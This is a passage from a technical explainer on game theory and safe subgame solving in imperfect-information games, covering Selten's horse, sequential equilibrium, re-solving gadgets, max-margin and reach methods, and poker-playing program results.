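| Player 1 hands over, player 3 chooses left | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 hands over, player 3 chooses right | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 hands over, player 3 chooses left | 0, 0, 1 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 hands over, player 3 chooses right | 4, 4, 0 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 ends the game | 1, 1, 1 |

Player 2 always knows the game's position when it is their turn, but the part of the game that starts there is not a proper subgame because it contains only part of player 3's information set. *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) lists two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 1 passes the move to player 2, who ends the game, and player 3 plans to choose left with probability at least 3/4. Each player gets 1. In the other, player 1 gives the move to player 3, who chooses right, and player 2 plans to end the game with probability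 at least 1/3. Player 1 gets 3, and players 2 and 3 get 2 each.

The second kind depends on a plan that player 2 would not want to carry out. If player 1 passed and player 3 was going to choose right, player 2 would get 4 by handing over and only 1 by ending the game. The plan doesn't reduce player 2's payoff in this equilibrium, because player 1 never passes. But if player 1 expected player 2 to hand over, player 1 would pass to get 4 instead of 3, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

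### What beliefs add

To judge a plan at an information set, one has to know how likely each of its positions is. If play never gets there, the strategies don't determine these probabilities. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, solved this by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs, which give the probability of each position in every information set. It has to meet two conditions:

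- The strategies are *sequentially rational*. At every information set, the player who moves there does as well as possible from then on, given their beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- The beliefs are *consistent*. One can obtain them by supposing that players make every possible move with at least a small probability, applying Bayes' rule, and letting the extra probabilities shrink to zero.

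In Selten's horse, this rules out the equilibria with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2. Player 2's information set contains only one position, so Player 2 knows the position, and ending the game is not the best move there.

The equilibria in which everyone gets 1 remain, but only with suitable beliefs. Let b be the probability that player 3 assigns to player 2 having handed over the game. Choosing left pays player 3 b on average, and choosing right pays 2(1 − b), so left is at least as good when b is 2/3 or more. Such a belief is consistent, because player 2 might hand over by mistake at least twice as often as player 1 does. If player 3 believed that player 1 was more likely to have made the mistake, choosing right would pay more on average.

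Selten's own remedy, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, was a stricter *perfect equilibrium*, in which moves must remain best replies when every player makes small mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg report that for almost all payoffs, it selects the same strategies as sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson claimed that the consistent beliefs required by sequential equilibrium can always come from a single guess about what the other players are doing, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that some cannot.

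Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, object that sequential rationality can be too strict a requirement. They argue that player 2's plan to end the game is not a real threat. No equilibrium has player 2 handing the move to player 3, since player 3 would respond by choosing left. But the equilibrium they defend depends on player 2's plan, because player 1 would gain by passing if player 2 ended the game less than a third of the time.

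People who play the game don't settle on the sequential equilibrium. Neugebauer and colleagues had 378 participants play it for money. In each round, participants chose how often to make each move over 100 automatic plays.

| Opponents and length | Plays ending in 3, 2, 2 | Plays ending in 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing opponents, 50 rounds | 37% | 17% |
| Changing opponents, 111 to 230 rounds | 41% | 16% |
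| Same opponents, 111 to 230 rounds | 73% | 10% |

These results don't show that people accept player 2's implausible plan. The most common choice for player 2 was to hand over every time, which is sequentially rational if player 3 is likely to choose right. Players 1 and 3 often chose the moves that lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, so they did not find out what player 2 had planned.

Sequential equilibrium is a test for a complete set of strategies, not a way to solve the parts in order. Beliefs in a sub-game depend on how the players act in the trunk, and the best actions in the trunk depend on what will happen in the sub-game. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is sequentially rational for player 2 if player 2 believes that all three hands are equally likely. The strategies fail the test only at player 1's information set, where paper would do better than player 1's even mix. Solving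 only the sub-game doesn't include a check of that information set.

### A recent proof with this gap

Subgame perfection does not necessarily ensure good play everywhere in a game. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which agents can create other agents, such as a predator that adds more predators to its hunting team. Their Theorem 2 states that such a game has a subgame perfect equilibrium if its length is limited, all moves become public after each stage, and players have perfect recall. At the end of the proof, they infer from subgame perfection that the equilibrium "is sequentially rational at every information set of the game".

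Selten's horse shows that this does not follow in general. It does hold if everyone also knows the full state of the game at the start of each stage, since each stage then starts a proper subgame. But the model of Sharma and colleagues allows private observations. In their predator example, each agent sees only an 11 × 11 window around itself, so two agents may remember every move and still not know the exact state of the game. The proof assumes that the player to move can identify the position at the start of each stage, which may not be true.

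The theorem's conclusion still holds, because Selten proved that every finite game has a subgame perfect equilibrium. But if hidden information leaves no subgame except the whole game, the theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which may include bad plans for situations that never arise.

### When solving with a fixed trunk still works

Fixing the trunk does no harm if the opponent can exploit a bad strategy from inside the sub-game. Ganzfried and Sandholm state this as Proposition 2. Suppose that every strategy with an exploitability above ε in the whole game has an exploitability above δ in the sub-game, where the opponent can change only the moves made there. Then if a solver finds a strategy within δ of an equilibrium in the sub-game, that strategy and the trunk together are within ε of an equilibrium of the whole game. If their exploitability were above ε in the whole game, it would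 be above δ in the sub-game, which contradicts the solver's bound.

In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, player 1 still picks a hand in the trunk, but can now secretly switch to another in the sub-game by paying player 2 a fee of 1/2. As before, player 1 mixes evenly in the trunk. If player 2 always shows rock, player 1 keeps paper a third of the time and earns 1, and otherwise switches to paper and earns 1/2 after the fee. Player 1 then averages 2/3. If player 2 mixes evenly instead, player 1 averages at most 0, so solving the sub-game now rules out "always rock".

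The solver can still return a strategy that is not quite right, because it accepts any strategy that gives player 1 no reason to switch. With a switching fee of 1/2, player 1's best hand can earn up to 1/2 more than the worst. The three hands' payoffs always sum to 0, so the best hand can earn at most 1/3, with −1/6 for each of the others. This happens when player 2 shows rock with probability 1/2, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6. Proposition 2 therefore holds with ε = 1/3 and δ = 0. A fee of 1/4 would halve ε to 1/6, and if switching were free, the solver would accept only the even mix.

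In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, player 1 has no moves in the sub-game, and ε can't be smaller than 1 even with an exact solver. At the other extreme, Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a game in which player 1 first makes a visible choice among several games with hidden information. Each of these games is a proper subgame, so ε equals δ and solving them separately causes no extra loss.

Proposition 2 is weak because its condition is almost the same as its conclusion. Checking the condition requires knowing how exploitable strategies are in the whole game, which is the calculation that splitting the game was meant to avoid. Ganzfried and Sandholm call the proposition "admittedly somewhat trivial", but suggest that it could help classify games by how small ε can be for a given δ.

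Researchers had practical reasons to use unsafe solving anyway. Programs for no-limit hold'em, a form of poker in which players choose the size of their bets, could only approximately solve a heavily simplified version of the game. One program had an exploitability of 800 thousandths of a big blind per hand within its own simplified game, while a player who folds every hand has an exploitability of 750. The last betting round is small enough to solve exactly in a more detailed model once play reaches it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program did this, and it performed significantly better against the strongest programs from a 2013 competition than it did without this step. These matches didn't measure how much a perfect opponent could win, but Brown and Sandholm also found that unsafe solving sometimes produces strategies with low exploitability.

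## Re-solving a sub-game without making the whole strategy worse

Unsafe solving fails because it treats the opponent's earlier moves as fixed. Burch and colleagues published the first fix with a guarantee, for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Their method starts from an existing strategy and stores the opponent's value for each situation in which the opponent can enter a sub-game. It then looks for a new sub-game strategy that raises none of these values. The method is safe because the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. They call it *re-solving* because it needs values from an earlier solution.

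In all the examples below, player 2 re-solves and player 1 is the opponent.

### Where a public sub-game begins

An ordinary information set describes only what the player to move knows. Separating a sub-game safely also requires knowing which positions the other player can tell apart at that moment. Burch and colleagues therefore define *augmented information sets* for both players at every position. Two positions are in the same augmented information set for a player if that player has passed through the same information sets and made the same moves on the way to both.

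If a public sub-game contains a position, it must also contain everything that can follow, as well as every other position in the same augmented information set for either player. In rock-paper-scissors, the sub-game starts at R, P and S. Player 2 cannot tell these positions apart, so they form one set for player 2. Player 1 remembers the choice, so each position is a separate set for player 1. Player 1's three sets are the *entry information sets*, the different situations in which player 1, the opponent, can enter the sub-game.

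*Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) uses Kuhn poker to show how the definition groups positions into sub-games. Each player gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king, so there are six possible deals. If player 1 holds the jack, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 has the queen or the king, so those two deals belong in the same sub-game. If player 2 holds the queen, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 has the jack or the king, so the deal with the king and the queen belongs there too. Repeating this reasoning puts all six deals in the same sub-game. Both players see whether player 1 then checks or bets, so each move starts a separate public sub-game that contains all six deals.

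### Counterfactual values

The number stored for each entry information set I is player 1's counterfactual value there:

v₁(I) = Σ π₋₁(h) u₁(h)

- h stands for each position in I, and the sign Σ means that one adds up the terms for all of them.
- π₋₁(h) is the probability that player 2 and chance make the moves leading to h. It leaves out the probabilities of player 1's own moves, as if player 1 had played to get there.
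- u₁(h) is player 1's expected payoff from h onwards.

In Coin Toss, if player 1 plays on against player 2's blueprint from the previous section, player 1 gets an average payoff of 0 with heads and 1/2 with tails. Each side of the coin has probability 1/2, so the counterfactual values are 0 and 1/4. These values don't depend on how often player 1 plays on in the blueprint.

Player 1's expected payoff from the sub-game is the sum, over all entry information sets I, of v₁(I) times player 1's own probability of reaching I. If player 2 keeps every v₁(I) from rising, player 1 can't get more from the sub-game than before, whatever these probabilities are.

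Each stored value should be what player 1 gets by responding as well as possible inside the sub-game, even at information sets that player 1's current plan never reaches. An ordinary best response might include a bad move at those sets, because a move that is never played doesn't affect player 1's payoff. The stored value would then be too low. Burch and colleagues therefore use a *counterfactual best response*, which picks the best move at every information set.

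### The safety theorem

Suppose player 2 keeps the old strategy outside a public sub-game and plays a new one inside it. The joined strategy is no more exploitable than the old one if player 1's best counterfactual value does not increase at any entry information set (Burch and colleagues, Theorem 1).

The proof works backwards through player 1's decisions in the trunk. At the last decision before the sub-game, each option is worth the sum of the values that can follow it. Values inside the sub-game have not risen, and values elsewhere are unchanged, so no option is worth more than before, and the value of the best option hasn't risen either. The same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game, where the value is player 1's best payoff against player 2's whole strategy.

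This is a form of backward induction. It works despite the hidden information because player 2's strategy is fixed and values are assigned to player 1's information sets, not to single positions. It calculates a best reply to one strategy, which is easier than finding an equilibrium.

In Coin Toss, the unsafe method returned "always guess heads". This lowers player 1's counterfactual value for heads from 0 to −1/2 but raises the value for tails from 1/4 to 1/2. The theorem's condition therefore fails for tails, and exploitability rose from 0.50 to 0.75.

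The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Player 2's best strategy in Coin Toss is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise, which has an exploitability of 0. This strategy breaks the condition because it raises the counterfactual value for heads from 0 to 1/4, but the increase does no harm, since player 1 could already get as much by selling a heads coin. The theorem's condition doesn't account for what player 1 can get outside the sub-game, so it excludes some strategies that would be improvements.

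### The gadget game

To find a strategy that meets the condition, Burch and colleagues add an opening choice to the sub-game. The result is a *gadget game*, which any method for solving two-player zero-sum games can handle:

1. Chance picks one of the positions where the sub-game begins. It picks h with probability π₋₁(h) / k, where k is the sum of π₋₁ over all these positions.
2. Player 1 learns which entry information set contains h, and chooses to enter the sub-game or stop.
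3. If player 1 stops, the game ends. Player 1 receives k × v₁(I), divided by the sum of π₋₁ over the positions in I, where v₁(I) is the stored value.
4. If player 1 enters, play continues from h as in the original game, but with all payoffs multiplied by k.

Dividing by k makes the probabilities in step 1 add up to 1, and multiplying the payoffs by k cancels the division. Stopping at I then adds exactly the old value v₁(I) to player 1's average payoff, and entering adds the counterfactual value under player 2's new strategy, so both options are in the same units.

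Player 1 can guarantee the sum of the old values by stopping every time. Player 2 can hold player 1 to that sum by playing the old strategy, because entering is then worth no more than stopping. The value of the gadget game is therefore this sum. If a new strategy made entering better than stopping at any entry information set, player 1 could enter there, stop everywhere else and get more than the sum. This cannot happen in an exact solution, so every exact solution meets the condition of Theorem 1. Player 2 uses the new strategy in the real sub-game and discards player 1's part of the solution.

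### Rock-paper-scissors with the option to stop

In the previous section, the unsafe method could return "always rock" as a solution for player 2. We build the gadget game from the even mix, against which each of player 1's hands has a counterfactual value of 0. Only player 1 has moved before the sub-game, so π₋₁ is 1 at R, P and S, and k is 3. Chance picks each hand with probability 1/3, stopping gives a payoff of 0, and we triple all payoffs after entering.

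Let r, p and s be the probabilities that player 2 shows rock, paper and scissors. Player 1's counterfactual value is s − p for entering with rock, r − s for entering with paper, and p − r for entering with scissors. None of these may be above the stopping value of 0, which gives three conditions:

- s ≤ p
- r ≤ s
- p ≤ r

Together they imply that r ≤ s ≤ p ≤ r, so the three probabilities must be equal. The only solution is to show each hand with probability 1/3.

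The table compares this with what happens if player 1 has to enter, as in unsafe solving.

| Player 2's strategy | Value of entering with rock, paper, scissors | Player 1's total if forced to enter | Player 1's total with the option to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | 0, 1/4, −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Even mix | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

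If player 1 has to enter, the loss with scissors cancels the gain with paper, so all strategies look equally good. If player 1 can stop instead, the total counts only the gains. In each row of the table, this total equals the strategy's exploitability because player 1 gains with at most one hand. If player 1 gained with two hands, the total would be the sum of both gains, but exploitability would be only the larger one, since player 1 does best to show that hand every time.

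The solution is not always unique. In Coin Toss, Brown and Sandholm set the stopping payoffs to 0 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Player 2 then has to guess heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. Many strategies meet these conditions, with exploitabilities from 0.25 to 0.50. The blueprint is one of them, so the solver may return it unchanged, even though it has Player 2 forfeit a quarter of the time. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) note in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria.

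### How errors affect the guarantee

In practice, the stored values may be slightly wrong, and the solver may stop before it finds an exact solution. Burch and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the joined strategy then rises by at most

(n − 1) ε_S + ε_R

- n is the number of entry information sets.
- ε_S is the most by which any stored value falls short of player 1's best counterfactual value against the old strategy.
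- ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy in the gadget game.

If the stored values are exact, only the ε_R term remains in the bound. In rock-paper-scissors, a solver that returned a strategy of playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each would have an ε_R of 1/4. The strategy's exploitability in the real game is also 1/4, so the bound is tight here.

The other term allows for gains at one entry information set that are offset by losses at the others. Suppose the stored value for each hand is −0.1 instead of the correct 0. Player 2 could then show rock with probability 0.433, paper with 0.333 and scissors with 0.233. Entering is worth −0.1 to player 1 with rock, 0.2 with paper and −0.1 with scissors. These add up to 0, the value of the faulty gadget game, so player 2's strategy solves that game exactly. But in the real game, player 1 can choose paper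 every time and earn 0.2. The bound is also (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2.

A program can also re-solve each time it has to move. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) shows that the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most the sum of the solving errors and the errors in the stored values over all steps, so early errors do not multiply later ones. If a program re-solved ten times, with an error of 0.01 of each kind at every step, its exploitability would be at most 0.2. Each step has to use the values from the previous step, because the original blueprint no longer describes how the program has played.

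### Tests on Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues tested re-solving on Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game from an earlier section. It has two betting rounds and only 936 information sets, so they could calculate exploitability exactly. They used the first betting round as the trunk. Five betting sequences lead to the second round, so there were five sub-games.

A program can save memory by storing only the trunk strategy and the entry values, then rebuilding each sub-game strategy when play reaches it. CFR-D, an algorithm in the same paper, does this to solve games whose full strategy would not fit in memory. Burch and colleagues tested this approach first. They began with an almost perfect strategy, exploitable by less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand, calculated the entry values, deleted the strategy in all five sub-games and re-solved them.

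With safe re-solving, exploitability kept falling towards zero as the solver ran longer. Four times as many passes roughly halved it, as the theory for this solver predicts. With unsafe re-solving, exploitability stopped falling at about 0.080 chips per hand. Since the trunk was almost perfect, this loss came from how the sub-games were solved. Safe re-solving took about 0.1% longer. For both methods, the time ranged from a millisecond for 100 passes to 25 seconds for 6.4 million.

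The second test measured whether re-solving could improve a poor strategy. Burch and colleagues solved a simplified version of Leduc hold'em in which a player with a jack cannot tell whether the public card is a queen or a king, and a player with a king cannot tell whether it is a jack or a queen. Players still know how strong their hand is against a random hand, but a player with a jack can no longer judge how likely the opponent is to hold a queen, and so how well a bluff might work. In the real game, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The lower two rows show the results of re-solving the second round with full information about the cards.

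| Starting strategy | What was measured, in chips per hand | Safe re-solving | Unsafe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Exploitability | Approaches 0 | About 0.080 |
| Simplified, exploitable for 0.382 | Exploitability | 0.23 to 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Simplified, exploitable for 0.382 | Winnings against the starting strategy | 0.028 | 0.032 |

Safe re-solving lowered exploitability to 0.33 after only 200 passes and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000, a reduction of 24% to 40%. Exploitability did not settle on one value because any strategy that meets the limits solves the gadget game, even if a larger improvement is possible. The unsafe method ended close to where it started, but Burch and colleagues call this a coincidence. In other cases, it can produce a strategy that is less exploitable than the original or much more exploitable.

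Against the starting strategy, the unsafe method won 0.004 chips per hand more than safe re-solving. This is the unsafe method's best case, because the opponent plays the trunk as the method assumes. Burch also tested both methods against a best reply to the starting strategy. That opponent plays the trunk differently, and safe re-solving did better by about 0.2 chips per hand. The unsafe method is therefore reasonable only with reliable information about how the opponent plays the trunk.

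### Choosing lower stopping values

If the old strategy is poor, the best reply to it earns a lot, so the stopping values are high. The limits on the new strategy are then loose, and the solver can meet them without improving much on the old one. Burch tried setting the stopping values to what the opponent earns when both players follow the simplified strategy, instead of what a best reply to it would earn. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability after re-solving was 0.143 chips per game with these values, compared with 0.288 with the usual ones.

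Using the lower values weakens the guarantee, since there may be no strategy that keeps the opponent below all of them. Burch proves that if the stopping values are too low by a total of ε, re-solving raises exploitability by at most ε. This risk is small when the strategy is already close to an equilibrium, because the two kinds of values are then almost the same. The shortfall and the risk can be larger for a poor strategy, but re-solving can also improve it more.

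### Re-solving with neural networks

The Leduc tests used gadget games small enough to write out in full. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) adapts the method to neural networks that learn by playing sampled games. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should enter the sub-game or stop, while the main network learns how to play it. The stopping values are estimates of what the opponent gets when both players follow the blueprint.

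In rock-paper-scissors, Kubicek and colleagues started from a blueprint with exploitability below 0.02. Exploitability rose at first, while the temporary network was learning, then settled slightly above its starting level. They attribute the remaining increase to errors in the estimated stopping values, which correspond to ε_S in the bound above. One version without the gadget drifted towards a highly exploitable strategy, the best reply to the blueprint.

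They also re-solved every sub-game of Leduc hold'em and of small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, a card-bidding game. The gadget improved weak blueprints more than the other methods did. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, it slightly increased exploitability, even with extended training. This does not contradict the safety theorem, which applies only once the solver has found an equilibrium of the gadget game. An almost perfect blueprint leaves so little room for improvement that small errors in the solution can outweigh the gain.

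Kubicek and colleagues could not calculate exploitability in larger games, so they played the re-solved strategies against the blueprint. The unsafe method often scored higher than the gadget, much as it had against the starting strategy in Leduc hold'em. These matches do not show which method would do better against an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

### When little is public

Re-solving saves work only if the players share enough information to divide the game into small public sub-games. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see each other's marks. In the version that Šustr and colleagues tested, the only public information was the number of moves made, so each sub-game contained every position possible after that many moves. Their re-solving program did worse than a standard solver in this game, but at least as well in the others they tried.

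The gadget also needs a change when one augmented information set contains both a position and another that follows from it, which can happen if a player doesn't know how many moves the opponent has made. Šustr and colleagues offer the choice to enter or stop only at the earliest positions in each set. Otherwise, the gadget game may be ill-defined or may lose the properties that make it safe.

Another approach is to search only part of the public sub-game. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, which does this while using the re-solving gadget. Obscuro is the first program to reach superhuman strength at Fog of War chess, in which much of the opponent's position is hidden. Theorem 1 does not apply to a partial search, and Kubicek and colleagues note that extending the gadget's guarantee to one requires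 extra constraints.

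## Why a safe sub-game solution may still not be the best one

Safe re-solving guarantees only that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, a safe strategy can be poor too. In Coin Toss, for example, the re-solving gadget may return the blueprint unchanged. Later methods either choose more carefully among the strategies the gadget accepts or relax limits that exclude better strategies. In the examples below, player 2 is again the re-solving player.

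### Maximising the smallest improvement

The *margin* at an entry information set is how much player 1's best value there falls when player 2 replaces the blueprint with a new strategy. Re-solving requires only that no margin is negative, and the blueprint itself meets this requirement because its margins are all 0. In *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016) proposed maximizing the smallest margin. If player 1's best reply enters the sub-game, exploitability then falls at least in proportion to the smallest margin.

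Their *max-margin gadget* has no option to stop. Player 1 chooses an entry information set, chance picks a position in it, and play continues with the old stopping value subtracted from player 1's payoffs. Player 1 does best to enter where the margin is smallest, so player 2 has to raise the smallest margin first. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses a similar idea when a language model plays Twenty Questions, letting the opponent choose the hidden item again before each question.

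In Coin Toss, if player 2 guesses heads with probability p and never forfeits, the margins are 0 − (1 − 2p) = 2p − 1 for heads and 1/2 − (2p − 1) = 3/2 − 2p for tails. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at p = 5/8. Player 1 can still get 0.50 by selling with heads and 0.25 by playing on with tails, so exploitability is 0.375, compared with 0.50 for the blueprint.

### Counting the opponent's gifts

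Max-margin solving protects player 2 against player 1 playing on with heads, even though player 1 would rather sell a heads coin. Brown and Sandholm correct this with *reach subgame solving*, which accounts for what the opponent gave up on the way to the sub-game. Against the blueprint, player 1 gets 0 by playing on with heads and 0.50 by selling, so playing on is a mistake that gives up 0.50. Brown and Sandholm call this amount a *gift*. Player 2 can let the value to player 1 of playing on with heads rise by up to 0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to stop selling.

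The method adds the gift to the stopping value for heads, which becomes 0.50. The value for tails stays the same because player 1 already does better by playing on there. The margins are now 2p − 1/2 and 3/2 − 2p, which are equal at p = 1/2, and exploitability falls to 0.25. With the same adjustment, the ordinary re-solving gadget allows any p from 1/4 to 3/4. This range includes the best strategy, p = 1/4, but the gadget does not make a solver choose it.

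A program that re-solves whichever sub-game it reaches must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing sub-games, and that the blueprint guesses evenly in both. If player 2 re-solves only one of them, always guessing tails there is optimal. Playing on with heads is then worth (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, the same as selling. If player 2 always guesses tails in both, playing on with heads is worth 1, and exploitability returns to the blueprint's 0.25. The program can avoid this by dividing the gift between the sub-games, so that the value for heads rises by at most 0.50 in each.

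A gift may also be smaller than the blueprint suggests. If selling leads to another sub-game that player 2 also re-solves, the value of selling might fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on the gift, counting only alternatives that would have ended the game immediately. They prove that if player 1's best reply enters a sub-game through an information set with a positive margin, re-solving that sub-game lowers exploitability by at least the margin, weighted by the probability that the moves of player 2 and chance allow play to reach that set.

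### The poker tests of 2017

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on shortened forms of no-limit hold'em, for which they could calculate exploitability. Their blueprints treated many different hands as the same. In flop hold'em, for example, they sorted 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. They then re-solved with full information about the cards. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

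| Method | Flop hold'em, 200 groups | Flop hold'em, 2,000 groups | Flop hold'em, 30,000 groups | Turn hold'em, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach re-solving with estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

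Counting gifts helped only slightly because the sub-games began after public cards were dealt, and the gift was divided among all 1,755 possible deals. Each share was small, and many deals did not need theirs. Multiplying every share by 1,755 reduced exploitability in turn hold'em from 233.5 to 175.5, but it weakens the guarantee and increased exploitability in at least one other test.

The largest gains came from changing the stopping values. Brown and Sandholm replaced what player 1 could earn against the blueprint with estimates of what player 1 would earn if player 2 played the sub-games as well as possible. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, max-margin solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is within 2Δ of the lowest that can be reached by changing only the sub-games. They proved this for games in which all moves are public.

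A rough model can estimate values well even if its strategies are poor. In one flop game, a model 0.02% the size of the full game produced strategies with exploitabilities of 112 and 21. But its estimate of the game's value for the second player was 35, close to the true 37.

Strict limits also make a solver sensitive to small errors in these estimates. Suppose the stopping values at two entry information sets are 1 and 10. One strategy lowers player 1's values to 0.99 and 9.99, while another changes them to 1.01 and 0. The methods above choose the first because the second exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm instead treated each stopping value as uncertain, which favours the second. In flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, this reduced exploitability from 30.1 with plain estimates to 10.5, before they counted any gifts.

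Re-solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint does not include. Earlier programs treated such a bet as one of the sizes they knew. In a test with one missing bet size, that approach had an exploitability of 1,465, compared with 150 for re-solving after the bet and 119 for reach max-margin. Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands.

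### A guessing game with a poor blueprint

Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin solving can exclude the best strategy, although researchers had long agreed that it improves on re-solving. In their version of matching pennies, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 2 guesses or forfeits. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for forfeiting. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads and tails equally often, which guarantees 0.5 on average.

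The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. Against heads it earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and against tails it earns 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The re-solving gadget therefore accepts any strategy that earns player 2 at least 0 against heads and at least −0.5 against tails.

| Player 2's strategy | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
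| Blueprint | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 0.75, tails 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four strategies solve the re-solving gadget, including the blueprint, even though forfeiting is never better than guessing. The max-margin gadget has only one solution. If player 2 guesses heads with probability p, the improvement, or margin, is p against heads and (1 − p) + 0.5 = 1.5 − p against tails. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at p = 0.75, where both are 0.75. The even mix is not a solution because its margins are 0.5 and 1, and the smaller one is below 0.75.

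Max-margin solving measures improvement relative to the blueprint's values. The blueprint does badly against tails, so even a weak reply to tails counts as a large improvement, and the solver focuses on improving the reply to heads. A real opponent compares the new payoffs with each other and chooses tails, which limits player 2 to 0.25.

### What a gadget can and cannot recover

Kubíček and colleagues compare safe strategies with an *optimal continuation strategy*, which guarantees player 2 the most given that player 2's moves before the sub-game are fixed. In the guessing game, player 2 has made no earlier moves, so the optimal continuation is the even mix.

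They make three observations about gadget games:

- Different solutions of the same gadget game can have different exploitabilities in the whole game.
- In some games, no solution of either gadget is part of an optimal continuation strategy.
- Some solutions of the re-solving gadget can be less exploitable than every solution of the max-margin gadget.

Kubíček and colleagues show that both gadgets can miss the optimal continuation, using rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. This blueprint earns player 2 the maximum payoff of 1 against scissors. A safe replacement must also earn 1 against scissors, and only always playing rock does. Both gadgets therefore return the blueprint, which has an exploitability of 1, although playing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

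The even mix fails the test because it wins less against scissors than the blueprint does. Those extra winnings don't matter against a sensible opponent, who would choose paper, but the gadget has to preserve them because it limits player 1's value at each entry information set separately. A larger gadget could also model what player 1 can get elsewhere, but it would need reliable value estimates for those alternatives and would grow with the length of the game.

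### Gadget game sequential equilibrium

A solution of a gadget game can include bad play in places that player 1 never enters in that game, but chance or player 1 may still lead play there in the real game. Kubíček and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which chance picks situation A, B or C with equal probability. Player 2 recognises A but cannot tell B from C, while player 1 recognises C but cannot tell A from B. Each player then shows heads or tails. In B and C, player 2 gets 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. In A, player 2 gets 2 if they match and 1 if they differ, except that player 2 still gets 0 for tails against heads.

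Player 2's best strategy is to show heads with probability 2/3 in A and 1/2 otherwise, which guarantees an average of 7/9. Suppose the blueprint always shows tails in A and mixes evenly otherwise, which guarantees only 1/3. In the re-solving gadget, player 1 stops on learning that the situation is A or B. In the max-margin gadget, player 1 enters at C. Player 2's play in A then doesn't affect the result of either gadget game, so a solver may leave it unchanged, even though A occurs a third of the time in the real game.

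The proposed remedy is a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*. It is an equilibrium that one obtains in three steps:

1. Assign a positive weight to each of player 1's added opening choices. These weights are called the *prior*.
2. Require player 1 to make each of these choices with a probability of at least ε times its weight.
3. Let ε shrink to zero.

In the example, even a tiny chance of entering A gives player 2 a reason to play well there, and the solution becomes playing heads with probability 2/3. This requirement is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium because only the added choices need these small probabilities, and a solution that meets it is easier to compute. Kubíček and colleagues prove that for any solution of a gadget game, some refined solution is at least as good for player 2 at every entry information set, so searching only among refined solutions does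 not rule out any improvement.

The choice of prior still matters. In the guessing game, any prior rules out forfeiting, but if the prior gives more weight to heads than to tails, re-solving returns "always guess heads", which guarantees only 0, compared with 0.25 from max-margin solving. Kubíček and colleagues recommend a prior based on how often player 1 reaches each information set under the blueprint. Unsafe solving makes the same assumption, but here the prior only guides the choice among strategies that meet the safety limits.

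In Coin Toss, player 1's blueprint plays on with heads more often than with tails, so the prior favours guessing heads. The limit for tails caps the probability of guessing heads at 3/4.

| Method in Coin Toss | Probability of guessing heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
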